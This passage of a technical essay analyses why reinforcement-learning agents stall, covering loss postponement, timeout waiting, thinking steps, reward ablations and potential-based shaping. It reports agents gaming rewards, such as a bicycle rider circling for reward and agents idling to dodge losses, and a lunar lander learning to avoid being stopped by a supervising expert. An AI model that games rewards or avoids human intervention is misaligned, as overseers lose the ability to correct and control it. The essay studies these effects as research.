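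A clean test would retrain agents under several time limits and record where they stall. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) comes close. It trained agents on information-gathering tasks and cut an episode short when progress seemed to have stalled for a set number of turns. Cutting late had little effect, but on some tasks cutting after one or two turns lowered final performance, apparently because it removed useful exploration. The paper measured task performance, so it doesn't show whether the agents stalled less, but it does show that a shorter limit changes what an agent learns in ways unrelated to the incentive to wait. *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies episode length during training for this reason.

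If a stall depends on the timeout, showing the agent the remaining time should also change the stall. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested the effect of showing the remaining time, without retraining. Pairs of language models had between 240 and 360 seconds for a dialogue. Those that saw the remaining time at every turn did better than those told only the total at the start. To find out why, the researchers added a condition that repeated the total at each turn without the remaining time, which would be a useful control in similar experiments on stalling. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gave Claude Opus 5.5 different stated limits for the same task. No run reached its limit, so only the stated number differed, which separates a limit's effect on planning from its effect as a cut-off.

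*Engagement Process* (2026) retrained its agents, changing whether deliberation used up time. Each policy handled ten tasks in a row, earning 4 for each success and −2 for each failure or timeout. A policy trained in a setting where deliberation took no time was then tested with the clock running. It timed out in 88.9% of cases, and its average return was −14.98, compared with 10.07 for a policy trained with the clock running. The first policy's delays were reasonable under the rules it had trained on. Because timeouts were penalized, neither policy could gain by waiting for one.

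The effect of the learning target has the most direct support. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a simulated lunar lander during training, which ended the episode. The researchers set the reward for this phase to zero, so the lander should have kept its existing policy. When they marked the expert's stops as true ends, it learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. Marking the stops this way left the estimated value of continuing out of the learning target, so every stop looked like a loss of that value. The same error should make ending the episode attractive when that value is negative, but this experiment did not test that case.

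In a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five movement tasks while varying dozens of design choices. They found that the treatment of timeouts made no difference to performance, and suggest that the 1,000-step limit was too long for it to matter. Discounting supports this, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight. However, they measured average scores, which could hide a change in behaviour during the last few dozen steps.

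The continuing target also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent's estimate of a future that the agent never experienced. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) used such estimates to judge robot episodes that had run out of time. Its method was the best of those compared at recognising success and the worst at recognising failure, since it credited some timed-out episodes with a success that might never have come. If an agent overestimates a hopeless position in this way, it could keep stalling after a switch to the continuing target, even though the timeout no longer erases the loss.

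## The rival explanation: steps that buy computation

Agents sometimes stall when they have no loss to postpone and no timeout to wait for. On the computation explanation, the idle steps let the agent's network process its position for longer, which improves its later actions. An onlooker can't see this happen, so the case for it usually proceeds by elimination:

1. The wasted step has a real cost.
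2. Training removes costly actions that bring nothing.
3. So the step brings the agent something.
4. In a world that stands still and is fully visible, the only thing it can bring is more computation.

The third claim follows from the first two, so a critic has to deny 1, 2 or 4.

### Where the argument can fail

Claim 1 is false if delay leaves the agent's expected return unchanged or raises it. To defend the claim, a researcher has to show that c + (1 − γ)V is positive in the states where the agent stalls, and that no timeout is close enough to change this calculation. At the start of a Sokoban level that the network will probably solve, each step of delay lowers the expected return by about 0.22, so the claim holds there.

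Imperfect learning contradicts claim 2, which is better treated as a matter of degree. Training removes habits that lose a lot of reward more reliably than habits that lose little, so the argument is stronger when stalling often loses a lot of reward than when the loss is small or rare. Training also selects habits for their average effect. If the network can't distinguish positions where stalling helps from similar ones where it doesn't, it may stall in both. Claim 3 is then true of the habit as a whole, though false of many individual stalls.

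Claim 4 requires an environment with no events to wait for and nothing left to observe. A driver in a slow queue gains from waiting because the queue moves, and an agent with a narrow view gains from turning round because it sees more. A time limit also breaks the condition, because the remaining time shrinks even when what the agent sees stays the same. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the network sees the whole grid. This rules out outside events and missing information about the puzzle, but not the effects of the time limit.

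Even if all the claims hold, the argument does not show what the network computes. Direct support requires showing that something inside the network changes during the stall and that this change improves its later actions.

### What an agent needs to use an idle step

A recurrent network updates an internal state h at each step from the current observation x and its previous internal state:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

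The agent then chooses its action based on hₜ. If it stands still, x stays the same but h can keep changing, and a different h can lead to a different action. Without h, the network computes the same action probabilities every time it receives the same observation.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network of this memoryless type, a ResNet, on Sokoban. It had more than twice as many parameters as their recurrent network. They could read a plan of future box movements from its activations, but the plan was complete after one step, and further steps did not improve it. A memoryless network can still walk in circles, but this doesn't help it plan, because it restarts its calculation at every step.

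A network that receives a record of its own past actions can use it in place of a recurrent internal state, because an idle step adds to the record.

An idle step can help only if the network's internal state persists, the first pass leaves room for improvement, and the improvement comes before the action that matters. A recurrent network also computes while it makes useful moves, such as walking towards a box, without losing time. The gain g from an idle step is therefore only what it adds beyond the computation the network would have done anyway. This gain should be largest when the next useful move is hard to undo, as pushing a box often is. If the computation explanation is right, stalls should cluster just before such moves.

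### Thought states and thought actions

Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalized the explanation in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* Their "thought MDP" extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task, with a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state.

At each step, the agent is in an environment state s and a thought state τ, and its policy depends on both. It can take either an environment action or a thought action.

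| | Environment action | Thought action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Changes by the rules of the task | Stays the same |
| Thought state | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reward | Whatever the task gives | 0 |
| Discounting of later rewards | One factor of γ | One factor of γ |

A thought action is a non-progressive action that changes only the agent's internal state. Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action leads to one definite thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can reach a positive reward from every state. They also assume that the environment stays still while the agent thinks, which they note would be a poor model of driving.

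Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. The proof comes down to four steps:

- Thoughts don't affect rewards or the environment, so the best possible return from s is the same in every thought state. Call it V*.
- V* is positive, because a positive reward is reachable and no reward is negative.
- If the agent thinks k times before acting, it can get at most γᵏV*, which is less than V*.
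- If it thinks forever, it gets 0, which is also less than V*.

The agent could immediately take the actions it would take after thinking, and receive the same rewards sooner. This result counts against the computation explanation only if the agent's policy is optimal, and an agent in training doesn't yet have an optimal policy.

Hanna and Corrado therefore studied policy iteration, an idealised form of training. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy, then switches each state to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats. Suppose the current policy takes an environment action in thought state τ, and a thought action would lead to τ′. Acting is worth v(s, τ), and thinking first is worth γv(s, τ′). If the update selects the thought action, then

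v(s, τ) < γv(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

So policy improvement selects a thought action only if the current policy does better from the new thought state than from the old one. It must do at least 11% better at γ = 0.9 and about 1% better at γ = 0.99. If g is the difference between the two values, the first inequality becomes γg > (1 − γ)v(s, τ), which is the earlier condition for a worthwhile stall with no step penalty. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because thinking must also beat every other environment action.

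The same reasoning applies to several thoughts in a row. If one update selects two consecutive thought actions, each leads to a thought state with a higher value. The agent stops thinking when the next improvement is too small to make up for another step of discounting.

Hanna and Corrado discount a thought as heavily as a move, but they mention that a faster thought could be discounted less. If a thought took a tenth as long as a move, the improvement required at γ = 0.9 would fall from 11% to about 1%. An agent that stalls in a game spends a whole step each time, so the full discount applies.

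### Thinking that appears and then vanishes

Their main example has ten environment states in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end, two thought states and γ = 0.9. The initial policy always moves left, away from the goal, in thought state τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁. The next table shows what happens to an agent that starts in τ₀. The returns are calculated with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and an update that leaves the policy unchanged when two actions tie.

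| Iterations | Policy in τ₀ | Return from five moves away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move left | 0 |
| 1 | Switch to τ₁ first, except right beside the goal | 0.59 |
| 4 | Move right at once near the goal, switch first elsewhere | 0.59 |
| 10 | Move right at once everywhere | 0.66 |

When the agent is two moves from the goal, the first update compares moving right with thinking. Moving right leads to a state where the old policy would turn back, so it looks worth nothing. Thinking leads to τ₁, where the policy already heads for the goal, so it is worth 0.81. Beside the goal, moving right earns 1 at once and thinking is worth only 0.9, so the agent learns the direct move there first. This makes moving right the better choice one state further out at the next iteration, and direct movement spreads by one state per iteration until no thought actions remain.

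Thinking helps here because τ₁ gives the agent access to a good policy it already has. If both thought states started with the same policy, the agent would gain nothing by switching between them, and the first update would not select switching. This is why Hanna and Corrado emphasise the initial policy. The example also shows that the "computation" can be minimal, since one thought action only switches the agent from one existing policy to another.

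They tested the idea with a neural network in a 5 × 5 grid. The network could move or output the symbols A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. Its input included its own past outputs, so a symbol could influence its later moves. They first trained it to imitate an agent that went to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

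The pre-trained agent that could output the symbols learned much faster than the others. At first about 30% of its actions were thoughts, but this fell to about 15%, or two in a 14-step episode. A trained agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. An optimal policy would have walked the same route without outputting either symbol, so useful thinking can remain when training stops short of the optimum.

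Agents without pre-training never learned the task, with or without the symbols. A pre-trained agent that could not output symbols did learn it, but more slowly. After two or three moves down, the network tended to keep going to the lower right corner, so ordinary moves had some of the same effect as outputting an A. This bears on pacing because it shows that movement can usefully change an agent's internal state even if nobody designed it as a thought action.

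Thinking can also help an agent find its first reward. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of reaching a goal from τ₀, a 10% chance from τ₁, and a 20% chance of switching to τ₁. Its chance of reaching the goal by way of τ₁ is then 2%, twenty times its direct chance from τ₀. Hanna and Corrado prove that if the indirect chance is higher than the direct one, thought actions lower an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn.

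### What the assumptions about reward leave out

Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards because an agent could otherwise think just to delay a penalty. Policy improvement could select a thought action even if the thought made the loss slightly worse. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 1.1 one step later is discounted to 0.99, which is better than losing 1 immediately. So when values are negative, the fact that a thought action was selected doesn't imply that the thought was an improvement.

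The proof that an optimal policy never spends steps thinking assumes that the agent can always reach a positive reward. If the agent cannot earn any reward, thinking makes no difference to its return, so an optimal policy may think for any number of steps.

Together these assumptions make (1 − γ)V positive, which is claim 1 of the argument by elimination. They rule out loss postponement and free delay without evidence against either. The theorem can't show that a particular agent stalled to compute unless a researcher has first checked that the delay itself reduced the agent's return.

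Sokoban breaks the first assumption as written, because every step earns −0.1. The theorem can be extended to a penalty c that applies to thoughts and moves alike. Policy improvement then selects a thought only if

v(s, τ′) > [v(s, τ) + c]/γ

The right-hand side is greater than v(s, τ) exactly when c + (1 − γ)v(s, τ) is positive. So a selected thought still leads to a better thought state wherever wasting a step lowers the expected return.

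With the Sokoban settings and a value of 4, an idle step has to raise the value by about 0.23 to be worthwhile. The reward of 10 for finishing a level is worth about 4 if it arrives 30 steps later, a typical solution length. If we ignore the other rewards, an idle step is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by about six percentage points.

### Why thinking might survive training

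In the ten-state example, the agent stops thinking because it can store the right move for every state. The proof that optimal policies never think similarly assumes that the agent could immediately take any action it would take after thinking. But a neural network does a limited amount of calculation per step. If it can't work out the right move within one step, acting at once means making a worse move, and the best policy it can carry out may include idle steps.

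An older theory of rational metareasoning, developed by Russell and Wefald around 1991, includes this limit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the agent's state as its current beliefs, which each computation changes at a penalty but without any outside effect. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus that penalty, and the agent should stop computing when no computation has a positive value. Thinking can be optimal here because the agent can't act on a result it hasn't yet computed.

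Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for policies with limited computing time. For a given time limit, there are tasks that a policy with sufficiently more time can solve optimally, while every policy within the limit does arbitrarily worse. The proof also limits the length of each policy's program, so that a policy can't store all the answers. Ghugare and colleagues present the result as a reply to Hanna and Corrado, since it shows that extra computation can be valuable without pre-training or practice on several tasks. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Hanna and Corrado offered multi-task pre-training as one setting in which thinking could emerge and listed agents with limited capacity as a subject for future work.

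The theorem guarantees only that such tasks exist, but experiments suggest that extra computation also helps on some familiar tasks. Ghugare and colleagues tested networks that apply the same block of calculations repeatedly before each action. Across 31 tasks, more repetitions generally improved performance without adding parameters, and in the discrete tasks performance often peaked at five repetitions. *Looped Actor* (2026) reports that a network needed 16 repetitions to perform at its best on a set of Sokoban levels. In these experiments the extra computation took place within a single step, so the agents lost no game time. An agent that had to idle for several steps to get the extra computation might still do better without it.

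In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), thinking did use up the agents' limited time. The agents had 20 seconds to reach a goal in a maze as often as possible, restarting from a random square each time they reached it. A move took 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, an agent could imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds and fed the result back into its recurrent network. Imagined moves earned no reward and gave the agent no new information.

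After eight million training episodes, the agents still chose to imagine on about 30% of occasions. This took roughly 11% of their time, or about six of the 50 moves that would have fitted into an episode. They imagined more when they were far from the goal and at the start of a new route, and people given the same mazes also took longer to think in those situations. This pattern is hard to explain as random waste. But the researchers had built imagination into the agents as a separate action with its own machinery, so the agents had to learn when to use it. An agent that paces has to discover that walking in a circle can serve the same purpose.

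If agents stall to compute, they should also stall selectively, in the states that need more computation. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, derived how much an agent can gain by matching its computation to the difficulty of each state. Suppose 10% of states need eight rounds of computation and the rest need only one. An agent that recognises the hard states needs 1.7 rounds on average. An agent that uses the same average but ignores difficulty loses, on average across all states, at least 8% of what is at stake in a hard state.

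Extra computation did not always help in their experiments. They trained agents to choose how many rounds to run before each action, from one to eight, again without spending game time. These agents averaged 3.3 rounds over twelve tasks. They scored higher than the best agent with a fixed number of rounds on seven tasks and lower on four. On two of those four, the best fixed number was one. A network equipped to use an idle step can therefore still gain nothing from it on a particular task.

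Salla and Stepputtis also point out that it can be worth continuing through a round that brings no improvement if a later one brings enough. Suppose that V = 1, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and that two idle steps achieve nothing but a third raises the value of going on to 1.2. The three steps lose 0.06 and gain 0.19, so the stall is worthwhile, but an agent that stopped idling after one or two steps would only lose value. To discover this by trial and error, the agent has to idle three times in a row by chance. If it picks at random among five actions, one of which is to do nothing, that happens once in 125 attempts. A worthwhile stall may therefore never appear, and its absence doesn't show that the agent had nothing to gain from more computation.

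## How changing the reward can separate the explanations

The reward shapes the weights of an agent's network during training, but it usually isn't an input to the trained network. The network takes in an observation, and perhaps its own internal state, and outputs a probability for each action. If a researcher raises the step penalty from 0.1 to 10 for the trained Sokoban network, the network makes the same moves and gets a worse score. To find out whether the penalty affects stalling, the researcher has to train new agents under a different penalty, which is called a reward ablation.

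Some agents can respond to a changed reward without further training. Playfun, the program that pauses Tetris, scores possible futures before every move, so new objectives would change its play at once. Some networks also receive the latest reward as an input. Changing the reward gives such a network unfamiliar inputs, which may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to incentives.

A researcher can test other changes on a trained agent, such as imposing thinking steps or presenting harder problems. These tests take much less compute than retraining, but they can't show what the agent would have learned from a different reward.

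### Designing a reward ablation

The researcher changes one part of the reward or the episode rules and keeps the network, the learning algorithm and the amount of training the same. The part changed is usually the step penalty, the discount factor, the terminal loss (the negative reward for losing) or the time limit. If several settings change together, as in the Blade & Soul experiment, any of them could explain a difference in stalling.

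Changing a reward setting by a large amount can have little effect on the incentive to stall. For example, on a Sokoban level that takes another 30 steps, doubling the step penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the return lost by wasting a step only from 0.22 to 0.26. The penalty also applies to all the steps that follow, so V falls from about 4 to about 2, which offsets part of the increase. If stalling stays the same after this change, the researcher has learned very little.

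Changing the discount factor γ has the most mixed effects. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the gain from postponing a loss of 1 by 100 steps from 0.63 to 0.10, so agents should stall less to postpone losses. In a state where V stays near 1, it also reduces the value lost to discounting in each idle step from 0.01 to 0.001, so agents lose less by stalling to compute. The two explanations therefore predict opposite changes in stalling, which makes the test attractive. However, V also changes with γ, and training can become unstable when γ is very close to 1, so a change in stalling may only reflect worse learning.

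Training is partly random, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With three seeds per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real fall of 5 points is hard to tell from chance. With ten seeds the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect the fall. Testing each agent on more levels doesn't solve this problem, because the variation is between agents.

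To compare the explanations, the researcher needs to record not only the average number of idle steps per episode but also when each stall starts, how many steps remain, whether the agent can still win, and whether the stall ends in a useful move or only at the timeout. The success rate is just as important, because it shows whether the idle steps helped with the task.

### What each explanation predicts

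The table gives predictions for agents that have learned to follow their incentives reasonably well. "Near-indifference" means that a wasted step doesn't reduce the agent's return, or reduces it by less than the agent's learning errors. Free thinking steps carry no penalty or discounting and don't count towards the time limit.

| Change | Near-indifference | Loss postponement | Timeout waiting | Computation |
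|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher step penalty | Less stalling, no fall in success | Less stalling, no fall in success | Shorter waits, no fall in success | Usually less stalling and less success |
| Terminal loss set to zero | Little change | Stalling stops | Stalling stops if it avoided that loss | Stalling continues, perhaps less often |
| Longer time limit | Same or more stalling | Stalls start at the same point but last longer | Stalls start later or disappear | No change |
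| Free thinking steps | No change | No change | No change | Less stalling, same or better success |
| Network without memory | Stalling continues | Stalling continues | Stalling continues if the network sees the time | Stalling stops |
| Harder problems | Slightly more stalling | More stalling | More stalling | More stalling, until thinking no longer helps |

**Higher step penalty.** A higher penalty breaks ties and makes the difference between acting and waiting easier to learn. A high enough penalty stops the agent from postponing losses. Raising the penalty also shortens waits for a timeout. With γ = 0.99 and a loss of 1, an agent should wait out the last 68 steps at a penalty of 0.02, but only the last 28 at 0.04. In these cases the idle steps did not help with the task, so removing them should not lower the success rate, and may raise it if the agent had been avoiding a gamble that it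 sometimes wins. Under the computation explanation, some thinking is no longer worth the penalty, and the agent loses whatever that thinking achieved.

**Setting the terminal loss to zero** removes the agent's reason to postpone losing. But if there is also no step penalty, stalling and losing both return 0, and the agent may keep stalling because neither is better. The researcher should therefore keep a small step penalty. Setting the loss to zero also stops agents from waiting for a timeout to avoid a loss, but it would not affect the simulated pedestrians, who stood still to save energy.

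The other two columns can also change a little. In an even contest with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, removing the penalty for losing raises V from 0 to 0.5, so each wasted step reduces the expected return by 0.005 more at γ = 0.99. Computation also becomes less valuable, since thinking that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points is worth 0.10 with the penalty and 0.05 without it. The clearest sign of loss postponement is therefore that stalls disappear from lost positions but continue in promising ones.

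If the time limit is longer, an agent that loses nothing by delay has more time to spare. An agent that postpones a loss because of discounting starts stalling at the same point as before, but the timeout interrupts it later. An agent that waits for the timeout should start stalling later, or lose at once if it reaches the bad position too early. Stalling to compute should not depend on the limit, provided the old limit left enough time to think and then act.

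**Free thinking steps** should replace idle steps only if the agent was using idle steps to compute. The researcher can impose them just before the agent would usually stall. However, they may also let a recurrent network count time, so a network that had learned to idle only in its first few steps might stop idling for that reason. The researcher can check for this by showing the network an unrelated level during the imposed steps, which advances its internal state without letting it work on the current puzzle.

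A network without memory has the same reward incentives as a recurrent one, but it gains nothing from seeing the same observation again. It also can't count steps, so the researcher has to show it the remaining time to test whether it waits for the timeout. Differences in skill complicate the comparison. After the same two billion steps of training, Taufeeque and colleagues' memoryless network solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and their recurrent one solved 76.6%. Retraining the recurrent network with its internal state reset after every step would give a closer comparison.

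All four explanations predict at least slightly more stalling on harder problems. A lower chance of success lowers V, so the agent loses less by delaying. The agent also reaches more lost positions and may have more to gain from thinking. A better test compares levels that the agent solves only with imposed thinking steps to levels that it fails with or without them. Stalling for computation should be more common on the levels where thinking helps, to the extent that the network can tell the two kinds apart. Stalling to postpone a loss should be more common on the levels that the agent fails either way.

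### Why less stalling proves little

The most obvious experiment is to raise the step penalty and see whether the agent stalls less. All four explanations usually predict that it will. The higher penalty applies to each extra step, whether the agent stalls because the penalty for delay was small or because it uses the time to think. A fall in stalling shows that the behaviour responds to reward, which is some evidence against a fixed habit, but it does not show what the agent gained by stalling.

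The computation explanation allows an exception. Suppose there is no discounting and one idle step lets the agent find a route that is three moves shorter. The idle step incurs a penalty of c but the shorter route avoids 3c, so thinking gives the agent a net gain of 2c, which grows with the penalty. If stalling survives a large increase in the penalty and the agent also finishes in fewer steps overall, that favours the computation explanation.

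A more informative experiment varies the penalty for delay and the usefulness of computation separately. The researcher trains four groups of agents, with a low or high step penalty and with or without free thinking steps. The researcher then checks whether success falls along with stalling when the penalty rises, and whether free thinking steps replace the stalls.

If the agent stalled only because of its reward structure, the higher penalty should not reduce success, with or without free thinking steps. If it stalled to compute, the higher penalty should reduce success, and free thinking steps should restore it. If free thinking steps do not restore the lost success, the penalty probably reduced it in some other way, such as by disrupting training.

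### Two agents that stall equally often

Two hypothetical agents play a puzzle game with undiscounted rewards. Each step has a penalty of 0.01, solving a level gives a reward of 1, and a mistake that ruins the level ends it with a reward of −0.3. A level takes ten useful moves, and the time limit is 20 steps. One level in five is hard. Both agents solve every easy level without idling and idle for ten steps on every hard one, so they average two idle steps per level.

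On hard levels, the waiting agent uses its first ten steps to get into a position where any further move ruins the level. Idling until the timeout then reduces its reward by 0.1, while ruining the level would reduce it by 0.3. The computing agent idles at the start, which raises its chance of solving a hard level from 50% to 75%. Solving a level is worth 1.3 more than ruining it, so idling gains the agent 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325, before subtracting the same 0.1 penalty.

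The next table shows what each agent should do after retraining, if it learns the best response to its new incentives.

| Training condition | Waiting agent: idle steps per level | Waiting agent: levels solved | Computing agent: idle steps per level | Computing agent: levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 2 | 80% | 2 | 95% |
| Step penalty of 0.04 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 90% |
| No terminal loss | 0 | 80% | 2 | 95% |
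| Time limit of 60 steps | 0 | 80% | 2 | 95% |
| Ten free thinking steps | 2 | 80% | 0 | 95% |
| Penalty of 0.04 and ten free thinking steps | 0 | 80% | 0 | 95% |

At a penalty of 0.04 per step, ten idle steps reduce the reward by 0.4, which is more than either agent gains from them. Both agents stop idling, so a researcher who recorded only idle steps could not tell them apart. But the computing agent now solves fewer levels, and giving it thinking steps without a penalty brings its success rate back to 95%. The waiting agent still solves 80%, because the hard levels it now ruins are ones it already failed by running out of time.

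The other changes separate the agents without relying on success. Without the terminal loss, the waiting agent has nothing to avoid. With a limit of 60 steps, it would have to idle for 50 steps for a total penalty of 0.5, so it accepts the loss of 0.3 instead. The computing agent still benefits from thinking in both cases.

The agents would also differ in when they idle, with the computing agent stalling at the start of a level and the other at the end. Timing alone would not prove that the early stalls were for computation, though, because discounting can also mean that a delay at the start of a long task barely reduces the return. The gain from computation varies between levels, so a computing agent would give up its stalls gradually as the penalty rose.

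### Changing rewards without changing incentives

Any change to the reward can affect learning as well as incentives. A useful control is therefore to change the rewards in a way that leaves the best policies the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave such a method, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

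F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show why the exact form of an added reward matters. An agent on a short path loses 1 per step and receives 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. The agent now gains 2 for a step forwards and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. The slides quote a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rider received a reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

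With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the path, a step forwards adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. Going forwards and back therefore reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

In general, most of the added rewards cancel. When the agent enters a state it receives that state's potential, and when it leaves it pays the potential back. The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount:

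Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s and Q′ is the same value after shaping. The ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that was nearly optimal remains nearly optimal. This matters for trained agents, which are rarely optimal.

The cost of a wasted step doesn't change either. If the agent stays in s, it receives an extra γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which raises the effective step penalty by (1 − γ)Φ(s). But V falls by Φ(s), so

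c′ + (1 − γ)V′ = c + (1 − γ)Φ(s) + (1 − γ)[V − Φ(s)] = c + (1 − γ)V

Shaping can therefore change the rewards a lot without changing the agent's reason to stall. Suppose a game gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no step penalty and γ = 0.99, and the potential is −1 during play and 0 after the game ends. Shaping then adds 0.01 to each ordinary step and 1 to the final step, so a win gives 2 and a loss gives 0. None of the rewards are negative now, but postponing a loss increases the return by as much as before, because the agent collects 0.01 for every step it survives. A researcher who removes a terminal penalty for losing has to check that a survival reward hasn't replaced it.

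A researcher can train one group of agents with the original rewards, one with potential-based shaping and one with a higher step penalty. If stalling falls only with the higher penalty, the agents are probably responding to the cost of delay. If it falls just as much with shaping, the original stalls may have come from poor learning, since shaping doesn't change the incentives.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that has the potential added to its initial action values. The potential can therefore help or mislead the learner, as an initial guess at those values can. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for every learning rule or for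 neural networks in general. His review describes experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory the constant should make no difference.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but changing their size affected learning much less than changing the size of the ordinary terms. A researcher should still try more than one potential, because the speed of learning depends on which one is used, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

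Time limits need particular care. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the return after shaping as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the original return, s₀ the first state and s_T the last. The agent can't change the first state, but it may be able to choose where it ends up. If an episode times out after 100 steps in a state with a potential of 5, the last state adds 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8, to the return. An agent could then profit by waiting in that state for the timeout, so the control would itself cause stalling.

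To prevent this, the designer sets the potential to zero whenever the algorithm treats the episode as over. That includes timeouts under the cut-off target, which counts any reward after a timeout as zero. Under the continuing target, the estimated value of the next state contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the extra term if the estimate is accurate.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged, but if the algorithm adds an entropy bonus of fixed strength, larger rewards make the bonus less important. With a bonus strength of 0.01 and a gap of 0.02 between acting and waiting, the agent wastes about 12% of its steps. Doubling all the rewards doubles the gap and reduces the waste to about 2%. A large fall like this suggests that the bonus was causing the wasted steps.

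### What else retraining changes

A retrained agent may play better or worse than the original and so reach different states. Suppose an agent reaches a lost position in 40% of episodes and stalls in half of those. If retraining improves its play so that it reaches a lost position in only 20% of episodes, stalling falls from 20% of episodes to 10%, even though the agent responds to lost positions as before. To avoid this, the researcher can start all the agents from the same saved positions. A recurrent network also needs a suitable internal state, which the researcher can build up by running it on the same observations leading up to each saved position.

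The agents being compared also need equal amounts of training. Taufeeque and colleagues' recurrent network solved 66.6% of medium-difficulty levels after 500 million steps and 76.6% after two billion, so an agent retrained for fewer steps would be less skilled even with the same reward.

A stall can outlast its cause if the researcher continues training the old agent under the new reward. An agent that idles with probability 0.999 in some state tries something else only about once in a thousand visits, so it gets little evidence that acting has become worthwhile. Training a new agent from scratch avoids this problem, but the new agent may never discover a useful stall if the benefit comes only after several idle steps.

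Testing both the old agent and agents trained from scratch under the new reward can help. If the old agent keeps stalling but the new agents never do, the stall may be a leftover habit, or it may be useful behavior that the new agents failed to learn. The researcher can then prevent the old agent from idling and compare its returns with and without the stalls. If the returns are higher without them, the stall is a leftover habit, and if they are lower, the new agents have probably missed something useful.

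The original cause of stalling can also disappear during the same training run. An agent may learn to stall while it still plays badly and expects to lose, then keep stalling after it becomes good enough to win. The card-playing agent that stopped playing after early losses had this kind of problem. Saved copies from different stages of training show when stalling began and how well the agent played at the time.

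Penalties also alter exploration. A mild penalty can encourage an agent to try new actions, but a harsh one can teach it to end episodes quickly, before it has learned what it could achieve by thinking. If an agent doesn't stall under a high penalty, it may therefore be because it never discovered when stalling was worthwhile, rather than because the penalty outweighed the benefit.

A single agent can stall for two reasons, and if they apply in different states, the researcher can count the stalls separately. Taufeeque and colleagues left out some of the circling on unsolvable levels because it continues until the timeout, so including it would have made their totals depend heavily on the time limit.

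Two reasons for stalling are harder to separate when either is enough to sustain it. Suppose an agent incurs a penalty of 0.01 for each idle step but gains 0.02 by postponing a loss and 0.03 through computation. If the researcher removes the loss, the agent still gains 0.02 per idle step and continues to stall. If the researcher instead removes the network's memory, and with it the gain from computation, the agent still gains 0.01 and continues to stall. Either experiment alone would suggest that the cause it removed had no effect. The agent stops stalling only when the researcher removes both the loss and the memory.

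## The Sokoban network that paces before it pushes

The Sokoban network that walks in circles before it touches a box is a good test of the computation explanation. At the start of a level it has no loss to postpone, the time limit is more than 80 steps away, and a wasted step lowers its expected return. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of planning during the circles, gave the network thinking steps that carried no penalty, and trained new networks that could wait at a smaller penalty. The last experiment is a reward ablation, though it changed the total penalty for waiting only slightly.

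### The game and the network

Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network receives the whole grid as an image with one pixel per square. It loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it removes from a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level, with γ = 0.97. The tests had a limit of 120 steps, the longest limit used in training.

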